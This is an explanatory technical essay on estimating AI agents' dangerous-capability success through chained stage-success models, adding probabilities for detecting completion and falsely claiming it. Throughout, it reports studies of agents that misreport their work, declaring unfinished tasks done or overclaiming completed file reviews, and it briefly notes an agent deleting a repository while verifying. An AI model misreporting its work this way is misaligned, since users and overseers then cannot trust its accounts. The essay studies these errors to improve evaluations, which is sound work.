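# Adding detection and false-completion probabilities to chained stage-success models

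## How stage success rates are multiplied into an end-to-end estimate

A chained stage-success model estimates how likely an AI agent is to complete a long task. The evaluator splits the task into stages, measures how often the agent completes each one, and multiplies the rates. An agent here means a language model plus the software that repeatedly prompts it and lets it run commands, open web pages or move a robot arm. Evaluators mostly use these models when success is rare and would be dangerous, as with an agent that sets up its own servers or acquires money without anyone's help. The usual model includes only a success rate for each stage. It doesn't account for whether the agent notices that it has finished a stage, or whether it treats an unfinished stage as finished.

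### Why evaluators want an upper bound

A developer who wants to release a powerful model may have to explain why the risk is acceptable. One way to do this is with a safety case, which *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* describes as a structured argument built on evidence. The most direct safety case is an inability argument, which holds that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Supporting it requires an upper bound on the true probability that the model succeeds, usually at a stated confidence.

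Showing that an agent can't do a task takes many more trials than showing that it can, because one success is enough to show ability but a few failures are only weak evidence of inability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) reanalyzed published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims imply. Showing that success is rare isn't enough either, since *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for a dangerous task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

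The end-to-end method runs the whole task many times and counts the successes. Its estimate is unbiased, but when the true probability is P, it takes 1/P runs on average to see one success. If the true rate is 1 in 400, a hundred full runs will show no successes about 78% of the time, since (399/400)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78. A hundred straight failures are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 3%, twelve times the true one. Lowering that bound to 1 in 400 would take roughly 1,200 runs without a success. Each run may last hours, and often a person has to watch it. For example, UK AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public implementation of ten tasks from Google DeepMind, by default has a human approve every step the agent takes.

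### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a less resource-intensive procedure, the milestone method, in 2024. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, the evaluator first writes an ordered list of milestones, each a condition in the world that must hold for a stage to be truly complete. The milestones in DeepMind's Bitcoin task, for instance, are downloading wallet software, creating a wallet, and generating an address.

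For each stage, the evaluator then builds a prepared state, an environment where the agent starts "as if it has already completed the preceding subtasks". DeepMind made its prepared states from a human-written "golden" solution. Højmark and colleagues mostly drew theirs at random from the agent's own runs that had passed the previous milestone.

From each prepared state the evaluator runs the agent several times, ten in DeepMind's case according to Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Each of these runs is a stage trial. If the agent reaches milestone *i* in $k_i$ of $n_i$ trials, the estimated success probability of the stage is $k_i/n_i$. The last step is multiplication:

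$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1}) = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n$$

Here $M_i$ is the event that milestone *i* holds, the vertical bar means "given that", and $s_i$ is the success probability of stage *i*. The product falls quickly even when each stage's rate is high. For example, five stages at 91% each give about 62%. If the agent never passes some stage, the plain product is zero, which is useless as an upper bound. DeepMind's full version uses a Bayesian calculation that handles this case.

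The gain over full runs is easiest to see with two stages that the agent passes one time in twenty each, so that the whole task succeeds one time in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at stage 1. Everything the evaluator learns about stage 2 comes from the remaining five. The milestone method spends 100 trials on each stage instead. Variance, the expected squared distance of an estimate from its average, measures the difference:

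- For 100 full runs it is 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.
- For the product it is 2*s*²*v* + *v*², where *s* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.05 × 0.95 / 100 is the variance of one stage estimate. That comes to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

This formula gives a ratio of about 9.6. In ten million simulated repetitions, the variance of the product was 9.5 times lower than that of the full runs. The typical error is 0.5 percentage points for the full-run estimate, which is twice the quantity being estimated, and 0.16 points for the product.

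The comparison assumes that 100 trials of each half cost the same as 100 full runs. This is fair if a run that fails stage 1 continues until its budget runs out. If the evaluator can stop such a run immediately, the same money buys about 190 full runs, and the advantage drops to a factor of about five. Adding more stages increases the advantage, but with diminishing returns. In simulations that held the end-to-end rate constant, eight milestones did nearly as well as sixteen.

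The idea is much older than language models. Statisticians call it multilevel splitting, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes it as replacing one extremely rare event with a sequence of more frequent conditional ones. Engineers use a closely related method, subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail. Unlike states written by hand, the intermediate starting points in these methods come from the process itself. The algorithm either copies simulated cases that have already reached that stage or samples from the distribution of such cases.

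### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying conditional success rates does not require the stages to be independent. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for robots that leave one building and find their way into another, computes its stage rates from complete runs. If 400 runs start, 20 pass the first stage and 1 of those passes the second, the intermediate counts cancel and the product is 20/400 × 1/20 = 1/400, which is exactly the share of runs that succeeded.

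Replacing those later-stage counts with trials from prepared states introduces assumptions. Every milestone must be necessary for success, and the agent must have to reach the milestones in the listed order. The Bitcoin task fits well, because it is hard to generate an address before creating a wallet. DeepMind's "Build product" task fits less well. Its list puts signing up for a recipe service before installing the Flask web framework, but an agent could easily do these in the opposite order. A product of stage success rates that counts only the listed route misses successes by other routes, so the estimate is too low. Højmark and colleagues mostly found such underestimates when they graded complete runs on the final answer alone.

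The remaining assumption is that prepared states resemble the states an agent reaches by itself. An upper bound requires only that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in a real run than in the stage trials, whatever has happened earlier in the run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the stage trials do not test it.

Multiplying stage rates can give the wrong end-to-end estimate when a human's golden solution is tidier than the half-working files the agent would have left for itself, or less familiar to the agent. It can also fail when every stage rate is right on average. One example is a hidden factor that determines the outcome of all attempts in a run. If a model complies with a dangerous task in one run out of twenty, completing both stages, and otherwise refuses throughout, separate trials of the two stages each show a success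 rate of 1/20. The product is 1/400, but the true end-to-end rate is 1/20. Counting stage successes within full runs would have revealed the error, because every run that passed stage 1 would also have passed stage 2.

### What a prepared start gives away

A prepared state also differs from a real one in what the agent knows. For example, an agent may have to install a database server and then configure it. The first milestone is reached when the server runs and accepts connections, and the second when it has the right users and passwords.

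In a trial of stage 2, the evaluator supplies a machine on which the server is already running, tells the agent that the server is up, and instructs it to create the users. In a full run, nobody sends that message. The installer prints forty lines, including a few warnings. The service takes half a minute to start, and the first status query returns "starting". The agent has to query again and interpret the result correctly. It may wrongly decide that the installation has failed, remove a healthy server and start over. It may also make the opposite error, where the installer exits quietly, the server crashes a second later, and the agent tries to configure a server that is no longer running.

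The stage 2 trial cannot reveal either mistake, because it begins after they happen. The stage 1 trial will usually miss the first one too, because a grader that checks only the machine finds a running server and records a pass, whether or not the agent knows it succeeded. Grading by the state of the world is sound practice. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for robot tasks, with an evaluator that checks the outcome independently of what the agent declares. But this grading measures only success, so neither trial measures whether the agent recognizes that it succeeded.

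Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, come closest to measuring how much a false report of failure could matter. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and froze an agent just after it had successfully written to a database. They then restored that moment many times and let one of two models continue, with either the original success message in the history or a false message that the write had failed. The database was the same in both cases and contained the write. The models completed the whole task 49% of the time after the success message and 38% after the failure message. In the tasks where the write had added a new row, one of the models, claude-sonnet-5, added the row again in 51% of its runs after the false message, against 4% after the true one.

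However, the experiment compares true messages with false ones, and an agent in a full run more often gets no message or an ambiguous one. Getting no message may well do less harm than being told that no data changed. Still, the same completed step raised success by ten percentage points more when the history confirmed it, and a prepared start normally includes that confirmation.

An evaluator also cannot rely on agents to check whether a stage succeeded. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents working across several devices, reports that current agents do not consistently re-read or query a result after an important write. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that one model met the goal in 399 episodes of simulated physical tasks but failed to report it in 201 of them.

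Prepared states differ in how much they reveal about which stages are already complete. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests some household-robot subtasks in isolation, starting from moments in human demonstrations, and gives the planning model a list of the earlier subtasks, so the model is told directly what has been done. Starting from the agent's own earlier run can reveal less, provided the evaluator cuts the transcript at the point where the milestone was reached and adds no line confirming it.

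### Unaided, checked and announced runs

Full runs also differ in how much the agent learns about its own progress, so "the end-to-end success rate" is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies the kind of run. Three kinds of run need separate names, none of which are standard.

In an unaided run, only the agent judges whether it has reached a milestone. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the documentation for a general-purpose evaluation agent, describes an agent that works this way by default. The agent loops until the model calls a "submit" tool to signal that it is done, and it gets one submission. If the model stops using its tools, an automatic message suggests that it continue, or submit if it believes it has finished.

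In a checked run, a person or program rejects false claims of completion and the agent continues. The same software does this for the whole task when the evaluator allows more than one attempt. It scores each submission, and the model may try again after a wrong one. This kind of check corrects an agent that wrongly believes its server is running, but it doesn't help an agent that wrongly believes its working server is broken, because that agent never submits anything to check.

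An announced run is a checked run in which the evaluator also tells the agent at once when it has reached a milestone. CALVIN, a robotics benchmark of five manipulation subtasks in a row, is a well-known example. According to *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the official evaluator issues one subtask at a time and moves on as soon as its own program reports success. The paper's best robot policy completed all five subtasks in 62.3% of sequences, but it never had to determine that a subtask was over.

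Here, "detection" means the agent recognizing that a milestone holds when it does. In writing on AI security, the word more often refers to a defender catching the agent.

Stage success rates are usually measured from prepared starts, so the agent attempting each stage after the first already knows that the previous one is done. At the transitions between stages, the product of these rates therefore describes an announced run, in which the agent is told whether it has finished each stage. Within a stage, whether the product describes an announced run depends on the trial rules. A trial that ends at the agent's first false claim of completion is stricter than an announced run, where the agent would be corrected and carry on. Most dangerous-capability evaluations, however, are motivated by concern about unaided runs, in which nobody confirms the agent's progress.

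## The four ways a stage can end

When a stage trial ends, the milestone either holds in the world or doesn't, and the agent either treats the stage as complete or doesn't. Each of the four combinations leads to a different next step, so a model of the whole task needs a probability for each.

### The outcome table

A trial ends when the agent treats the stage as complete, gives up, or runs out of budget. Three probabilities determine how likely each of the four outcomes is. The success probability *s* is the chance that the milestone holds when the trial ends. The detection probability *d* is the chance that the agent recognises the milestone as reached, given that it holds. The false-completion probability *f* is the chance that the agent treats the stage as complete, given that the milestone doesn't hold.

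| | Agent treats the stage as complete | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Milestone holds** | Recognised success: $sd$ | Undetected success: $s(1-d)$ |
| **Milestone does not hold** | Mistaken completion: $(1-s)f$ | Plain failure: $(1-s)(1-f)$ |

The top row adds up to *s* and the bottom row to 1 − *s*, so the four outcomes sum to one:

$$sd + s(1-d) + (1-s)f + (1-s)(1-f) = s + (1-s) = 1$$

This doesn't require the agent's judgment to be independent of the truth, because *d* and *f* are already conditional on the truth.

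An ordinary stage success rate gives only the row totals, so it doesn't show either mistake from the database example. Doubting a healthy server is an undetected success, and trying to configure a crashed one is a mistaken completion.

The symbols in this table and its use for the stages of a chain aren't standard, but several groups have divided the outcomes of whole tasks in similar ways. *Done, But Not Sure* separates verified success, drifting on after reaching the goal, unsupported claims and never reaching the goal. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write code to control simulated robot arms and end each attempt with a call reporting whether they had succeeded. The team then compared each report with a hidden verifier's result.

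Other taxonomies fit these four endings less neatly. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists "premature termination", which means stopping before the task is complete. This category includes both agents that think they have finished and agents that openly give up, so it mixes false completions with plain failures.

### Four rates that share a name

Evaluators use "success rate" for at least four quantities. Suppose that in 100 trials of the server stage, the server runs at some point in 66 and is still running at the end of 60. The agent recognises 48 of those 60 successes, and it takes 10 of the 40 failures as complete. Then *s* = 0.6, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, and the four rates are:

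- Milestone ever reached: 66%.
- Milestone true at the end, *s*: 60%.
- Recognised success, *sd*: 48%.
- Success declared by the agent, *sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*: 58%.

The first three never increase down the list. The declared rate can be above or below the true rate *s*, and equals it when undetected successes and mistaken completions are equally common. In the example, these two errors nearly cancel, so the declared rate is 58% and the true rate is 60%, even though the agent is wrong about the server in 22 of 100 trials.

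A single benchmark can contain more than one of these rates. Lyu and colleagues score most of their tasks on the final state, but they also count intermediate checkpoints, which stay counted even if the agent later loses the progress. If an evaluator stops each trial as soon as the agent reaches the milestone, the first two rates are necessarily equal. Such trials can't measure *d*, because they end before the agent can notice or overlook its success.

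*d* is also easy to confuse with its reverse, the chance that the milestone holds given that the agent thinks so. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both for agents checking their first complete solution to command-line tasks. Correct solutions passed the agent's own checks about 90% of the time, but only about 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The two can differ this much when wrong solutions are common and many of them also pass.

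### Rules for the hard cases

Two rules settle most disputes about how to classify a trial. The row depends on whether the written milestone condition is met at the end of the trial. The column depends on what the agent does next, and what it says counts only as evidence of that action.

A milestone reached by accident still holds, so the trial counts towards *s*. Suppose the server starts only because the agent rebooted the machine for another reason. If the agent never checks whether the server is up, this is an undetected success. If it misreads an old log, concludes that the server is up and happens to be right, this is a recognised success, since the agent moves on and finds what it needs. A milestone reached by an improper route also counts, unless the route leaves the world in a different state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) discusses "corrupt success",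 other researchers' term for reaching the right end state while, for example, skipping required policy checks. If skipping a check would get an account closed the next day, the evaluator should include the check in the milestone.

If the agent reaches a milestone and then undoes it, the trial is a failure because the milestone doesn't hold at the end. If the agent still relies on an earlier passing check, the trial is a mistaken completion. Checking can itself undo a milestone. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. In one task, an agent told to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that deployed new code. The agent rebuilt the repository but still failed, while the same model passed without the instruction to verify. *Beneath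 the Surface* (2026) includes a sensible precaution, a prompt telling the agent that any edit after a passing check invalidates that check.

Some milestones are events, such as sending a message, which later steps can't undo. The evaluator should word these as "has happened", as Lyu and colleagues do for 4 of their 25 tasks. Damage the agent does in a later stage counts against that stage, whose trials start with all earlier milestones intact.

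A partly reached milestone counts as not reached. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an upload that succeeds for three files and fails for two, after which the agent reports that all five went through. If the milestone is five uploaded files, this is a mistaken completion. An evaluator who wants to credit partial progress should split the stage. The benchmark also counts a report as false when a tool returns an unknown outcome and the agent calls it success. The stage table instead counts such a trial as a recognised success if the upload worked.

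Hedged claims are harder to classify from text alone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts it as an overstatement when an agent says that a program "should start normally" after a test that never exercised the program's real services. In a chain, a hedge counts as a claim of completion if the agent then moves on or submits, but not if it goes back to check. The same rule applies to a closing question such as "shall I proceed?" Nobody answers in an unaided run, so an agent that waits for a reply has not claimed that the stage is complete.

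An agent can also move on without saying anything. In that case, its first step that relies on the milestone, such as trying to create a database user, counts as a claim. Work that doesn't rely on it, such as drafting the list of users while the installer runs, doesn't count. An agent may discover its error later and come back, but representing that requires a model with repeated steps.

If the agent makes no claim before being forced to stop, the trial goes in the right-hand column, because the agent never treated the stage as complete. Evaluators should still report these trials separately, since the agent might have made a claim with a larger budget. In the robot-arm benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 ended at a budget limit.

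Some agents write "success" whenever they finish, whatever the result. Advani found two such agent designs for AppWorld and excluded them because their status gave no information about their self-assessment. He also excluded runs in which the agent wrote no status. A chained model needs both groups, because habitual claims count towards *f* and silent failures belong in the denominator of *f*. A false-claim rate computed only among failures with an explicit status is therefore higher than *f* whenever some failures were silent.

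An agent that always claims success has *d* = 1 and *f* = 1. Its perfect detection rate is worthless as evidence, because whenever *d* = *f* the chance that a declared success is real is simply *s*:

$$P(\text{milestone holds} \mid \text{declared}) = \frac{sd}{sd+(1-s)f} = s \quad \text{when } d=f>0$$

The last case is a claim that the agent knows to be false. If the agent makes the claim and moves on, the trial is a mistaken completion, even though the agent itself isn't mistaken. The trial is also a mistaken completion if the agent tells the user the server is down but starts creating users anyway. If the agent says "done" but keeps repairing the server without telling the user, it hasn't yet completed the stage.

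### Why the agent's reasons can be left out

Two agents with the same *s*, *d* and *f* pass a stage equally often, so the product of stage probabilities is the same whether their false claims come from perception errors, habit or lying. *Done, But Not Sure* reports that, across ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. Its results don't show whether these agents misjudged the situation or used the report as a default exit.

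*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by giving them folders of files to review and checking which files they opened. It separates agents that falsely claim a complete review from those that leave the gap unmentioned and those that admit it. The difference between the first two matters a great deal for a study of honesty, but they often amount to the same outcome in a chain, since in both cases the agent hands over an unfinished review as finished. The paper defines overclaiming without judging intent, but the explanations it discusses concern what the agent learned in training. One is that graders rewarded reports that looked successful, and another is that doing the work and claiming to have done it always occurred together during training. The right fix may depend on which explanation is correct.

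The reasons for false claims also matter when an evaluator applies an estimate of *f* from one setting to another. If an agent makes false claims mainly to satisfy a grader, it may make fewer when it pursues a goal with nobody to satisfy. An agent that misreads status messages would probably keep misreading them.

### What *d* and *f* belong to

The values of *d* and *f* depend on the agent, prompt and environment together, not just the model. Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with two different sets of surrounding software. It claimed success after 36 of 37 successful runs and 13 of 38 failed runs with the first set, and after 30 of 34 successful runs and 11 of 41 failed runs with the second. These samples are too small to rule out chance, but they don't justify using one setup's numbers for another.

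The prompt has a clearer effect. *Done, But Not Sure* reran its simulated household tasks without two lines that warned agents not to report success just because things looked right. Its figures for the seven task types that end in a report of success imply that MiMo-Embodied-7B, a robotics model, correctly reported 68% of its completed tasks with the warnings and 86% without them. The rates for Qwen3-VL-32B were 43% and 52%. The rate for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, fell slightly without the warnings, from 92% to 88%. Such warnings are meant to lower *f*, but they seem to have lowered *d* as well in the first two models.

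An instruction to verify before submitting can have the same double effect, and it can also change *s*. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a verification instruction in the system prompt raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on one coding benchmark and 3.9 on another, but some models got worse. When *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave agents an extra hour on finished work, those told to validate each change scored no better than the others and resubmitted their work unchanged more often (18% of the time, against 3%). An evaluator who adds such an instruction therefore has to measure all three probabilities again.

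*Mingbird* (2026) stresses that telling an agent to check is also different from running the check for it. Software that runs the check and rejects a false claim turns an unaided run into a checked one.

Changes in the environment can affect how episodes end even when the prompt stays the same. *Done, But Not Sure* added two signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path, neither of which revealed whether the task was done. With these signals, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points as a share of all episodes, while episodes that ran out of steps without a report rose by 8.5 points. The transport assumption that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress for success rates therefore has to cover *d* and *f* as well. A finished stage may be easier to recognise in a tidy prepared state than in clutter the agent has left.

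### When the grader is wrong

The analysis so far assumes the evaluator knows whether the milestone holds. In practice a grader decides, and it can miss a success or credit a failure. For example, a script that checks only the default port for the server will fail an agent that reasonably chose another port. Grader error like this is not evidence about *d*, which concerns only what the agent recognises.

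Language models are particularly risky as graders here because their errors tend to agree with the agent's claims. Advani tested how well five models could tell false successes from true ones in customer-service transcripts. Given one of each, the best setup would have picked out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to grade transcripts with confident closing messages as successes. If such a judge counts six of the ten mistaken completions in the server example as successes, measured *s* rises from 60% to 66% and measured *f* falls from 25% to 12% (4 of 34). The agent then looks more capable and more reliable than it is.

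The evaluator also has to grade the claim, and it can grade incorrectly even when it reads the state of the world correctly. Some tasks in *Done, But Not Sure* ask whether an object is open or closed, or on or off. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on all of them because it only ever answered "success" or "fail". Treating that score as *d* = 0 would mistake an answer in the wrong format for a failure to detect the object's state.

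In an unaided run, grader error affects only the recorded result. In a checked run, it also affects what the agent does, because a wrong rejection sends the agent back to repair finished work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested this by randomly rejecting correct submissions from two models. The work still passed after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion over a chain of twenty requests by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit of having a checker.

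## How often agents miss a completed task or claim an unfinished one

Most published studies of these two errors measure whole tasks rather than stages. They show how large *d* and *f* can get, but an evaluator can't copy their numbers into a particular chain. Few report *d* or *f* directly, though readers can often calculate these values from the reported counts. Researchers have mostly looked at failures, so there is much more evidence on *f* than on *d*.

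### Household tasks with a separately graded report

*Done, But Not Sure* has the most complete data. Its evaluation framework, VIGIL, puts agents through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, 125 for each of eight types of task. In the easiest type, the agent has to click on a named object, and in the hardest, it has to get past an obstacle before operating something. The agent sees one first-person camera image per step and has between 5 and 40 steps. It isn't told whether an action worked. It is supposed to end each episode with a report, which is usually "success" or "fail". In one task type, the agent only has to say whether an object is open or closed, or on or off.

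A program then reads the simulator's hidden state and scores the episode twice. World completion, *W*, is the share of episodes in which the goal condition holds at the end. Benchmark success, *B*, also requires a correct report. For a whole task, *W* is therefore *s* and *B* is *sd*, so *d* = *B*/*W*. Dividing the number of false "success" reports by the number of episodes with an unmet goal gives *f*. The paper does neither calculation, but it publishes the counts for ten models. They imply the following values for four of them:

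| Model | Goal met | Goal met and correctly reported | *d* | False "success" reports | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 0.98 | 225 of 423 | 0.53 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 0.92 | 353 of 596 | 0.59 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 0.44 | 49 of 601 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 0.84 | 650 of 748 | 0.87 |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same number of tasks, so they would look equally capable if graded only on the state of the house. But their benchmark success differs by 19.7 percentage points, because InternVL ended about half of its completed episodes without any report. This doesn't appear to be chance, since InternVL's share of episodes without a report stayed at 66% when the researchers ran the whole set again.

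The paper also gives conditional report rates, which look similar to *d* and *f* but measure how often the agent sent any report. For unfinished episodes, the rate includes admissions of failure. GPT-5.4 sent a report in 86% of its unfinished episodes but falsely claimed success in 43%. For completed episodes, the rate also counts reports with the wrong content. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a report in 94% of its completed episodes, but its *d* is 0.84.

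Most of Claude's wrong reports came from tasks that ask about an object's state. Misreading a microwave door, for example, is a different error from failing to notice that a task is done. On the other seven task types, Claude's *d* is 0.96. InternVL's falls to 0.36, so InternVL's problem is missed completions.

Even within one model, *d* depends heavily on the task. InternVL correctly reported 46 of 63 successes (73%) at finding a hidden object, but only 20 of 99 (20%) at clicking on a visible one. A likely reason is that finding an object puts it in the camera image, while a correct click changes nothing that the agent can see. Gemini nevertheless reported all 115 of its correct clicks. InternVL's average of 0.44 is too low for stages that involve finding an object and too high for those that involve clicking on one.

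### Discrimination and readiness to claim

A high *d* can reflect good judgment or just a habit of claiming success. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the readiness to say "yes".

The standard version treats the agent's evidence of completion as a single number, *x*. This number varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when the milestone doesn't hold and *μ* when it does. The agent claims completion whenever *x* exceeds a threshold *t*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then *f* = Φ(−*t*) and *d* = Φ(*μ* − *t*). Writing *z* for the inverse of Φ, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1, gives

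$$z(d) - z(f) = (\mu - t) - (-t) = \mu$$

Lowering an agent's threshold for claiming success raises both *d* and *f* but doesn't change the difference between their z-scores. Psychologists call this difference *d*′ ("d-prime"), which is distinct from the detection probability *d*.

On the VIGIL counts, the difference is about 1.9 for Gemini, 1.2 for both Doubao and InternVL, and −0.1 for Claude. Doubao and InternVL are therefore about equally good at telling a finished task from an unfinished one, despite their very different benchmark scores. They differ in how much evidence they need before they claim success. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages is −[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]/2, which is −0.8 for Doubao and +0.8 for InternVL. Making InternVL quicker to claim success would raise both its *d* and its *f*, so it would need better discrimination to raise *d*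 and lower *f* together.

Claude's value of −0.1 means that its success reports carried essentially no information about whether the task was done. This is partly due to the questions about an object's state. Excluding them raises Claude's value to 0.4, assuming that none of its false "success" reports came from those questions. The same correction gives 2.1 for Gemini, 1.4 for Doubao and 1.0 for InternVL, so some of the gap between Doubao and InternVL may reflect a real difference in discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4 is also a 2025 model, well behind the current ones.

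Reasoning seems to have helped one model distinguish completed tasks from unfinished ones. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model, comes in a standard version and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before acting. The thinking version completed fewer tasks than the standard one (307 against 392), but its *d* was higher (0.86 against 0.48). Its *f* was also higher (0.38 against 0.25), so it claimed success more readily whether or not the task was complete. The difference *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), which measures how well a model separates the two cases, was 1.4 for the thinking version and 0.6 for the standard one.

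The model behind these numbers makes the strong assumption that evidence varies equally in both situations, and a single pair of *d* and *f* isn't enough to test that. It also treats every missing report as a decision that the evidence was too weak, when the agent may just have run out of steps. The counts also pool tasks of very different difficulty. Gemini completed 92% of the clicking tasks and 18% of the obstacle tasks, so its *d* comes mostly from easy tasks and its *f* mostly from hard ones. To compare discrimination between stages, an evaluator needs to measure both *d* and *f* separately for each stage.

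### What agents did after reaching the goal

When the ten models correctly reported a success, they did so on average within 0.9 to 1.9 steps of reaching the goal. When InternVL missed a completion, it mostly kept moving around the house after finishing the task, and only a small fraction of its actions from then on were reports. Gemini's most common action after reaching a goal was to report it. Models tended to report success promptly or not at all, which suggests that giving InternVL more steps would not have helped much.

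Adding signals for out-of-reach objects and blocked paths can change *d*, even though the signals carry no information about completion. With them, Qwen3.6-27B's *d* rose from 0.81 to about 0.91, and far fewer of its runs ended at the step limit without a report. Perhaps it wasted fewer steps on blocked paths and had more left to notice that it had finished. InternVL also hit fewer blocked paths, but its *d* only rose from 0.44 to about 0.48. Gemini's completion rate rose by 14 percentage points with the signals, and it reported nearly all the tasks it completed, so its *d* stayed at about 0.97.

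*Done, But Not Sure* also calculated what each model would have scored if every episode had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's benchmark success would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%, while Gemini's would have fallen from 56.4% to 45.8%. Gemini would have lost points only because "success" is never the right answer to a question about an object's state. On the other seven task types, always claiming success can't lower a model's score, because the benchmark doesn't penalize false claims about failed tasks. In a chain, those false claims would make the agent start the next stage before finishing the current one.

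### How often a failure ends in a false claim

Several other studies allow an estimate of *f* but not of *d*, because they recorded the agent's claims only for failures. Some give a range:

| Tasks | *f* | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service (Advani) | 0.45–0.62 | 17% of failures ended with an unclear message |
| Retail customer service (Advani) | 0.47–0.71 | 24% ended with an unclear message |
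| Telecom support (Advani) | 0.03–0.21 | 18% ended with an unclear message |
| Everyday apps in AppWorld (Advani) | 0.29–0.76 | Up to 3,120 further failures had no status |
| Work across several devices (*DevicesWorld*) | 0.58 | |
| File reviews (Smyth and colleagues) | 0.53–0.80 | Agents often didn't mention skipped files |

For customer service, Advani used 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer and a program checks the resulting state. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 1,730 failed. He sorted the failures by searching the agent's closing message for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", or admit failure, such as "I cannot". A manual check of 200 failures agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as unclear.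 The low end of each range counts none of these as false claims, and the high end counts all of them.

The share of failures with a clear false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to include arguments that an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. Advani's sorting covers only failures, and a high *f* alone can't show whether a model is bad at telling finished tasks from unfinished ones or just claims success readily. The 79% therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the better discrimination of the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B.

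The telecom result is the most interesting for a chained model. The simulated customer in telecom can check the phone or connection independently, and only 3% of failures ended in a clear false claim. A customer who can say "it still doesn't work" makes an unaided run similar to a checked one. Advani doesn't claim this caused the difference, since telecom was the only domain of its kind and contained just 15 false claims.

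A later study, *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), adds some support from runs of the telecom tasks in which agents had no simulated customer and stopped by calling a "done" function. GPT-4.1 stopped this way with a score of zero on 63 of 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 30. In one such run, the task required an internet speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the agent declared itself done when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps. The models differ from Advani's, and a score of zero doesn't always mean that the agent made a false claim. Still, an evaluator concerned about unaided runs shouldn't take *f* from runs in which a customer can object.

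The AppWorld figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so they are mainly of historical interest. Among failures with an explicit status, 75.8% were false claims of success. If all 3,120 runs without a status came from the two agent designs that Advani kept, including them would lower *f* to 0.29. False claims were most common on the easiest tasks, at 88% of failures with a status, compared with 70% on the hardest. This share also varied by app, from 65% for Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Spotify tasks mostly involve reading information, and Advani suggests that an agent can more plausibly claim to have finished such a task without changing anything.

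*DevicesWorld* gives *f* most directly. Its agents had at most 50 steps to finish a job spread over phones, computers and smart-home devices, such as reading a code on a phone and entering it in a desktop browser. Every failed run ended either with a false declaration of completion or with the agent running out of steps or time. False declarations ended 58% of failed runs overall, 75% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Qwen3.7-Plus. Despite its lower *f*, Qwen3.7-Plus completed only 9.5% of the tasks, against 12% for GPT-5.5, and usually kept going until it reached one of those limits.

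GPT-5.5's results also show that when success is rare, most declarations of success can be false. It succeeded in 12% of tasks and falsely declared success in 66%, so at most about 15% of its declarations were true. The same model had an *f* of 0.56 when it ran inside UFO³, a framework that splits a job into subtasks for each device.

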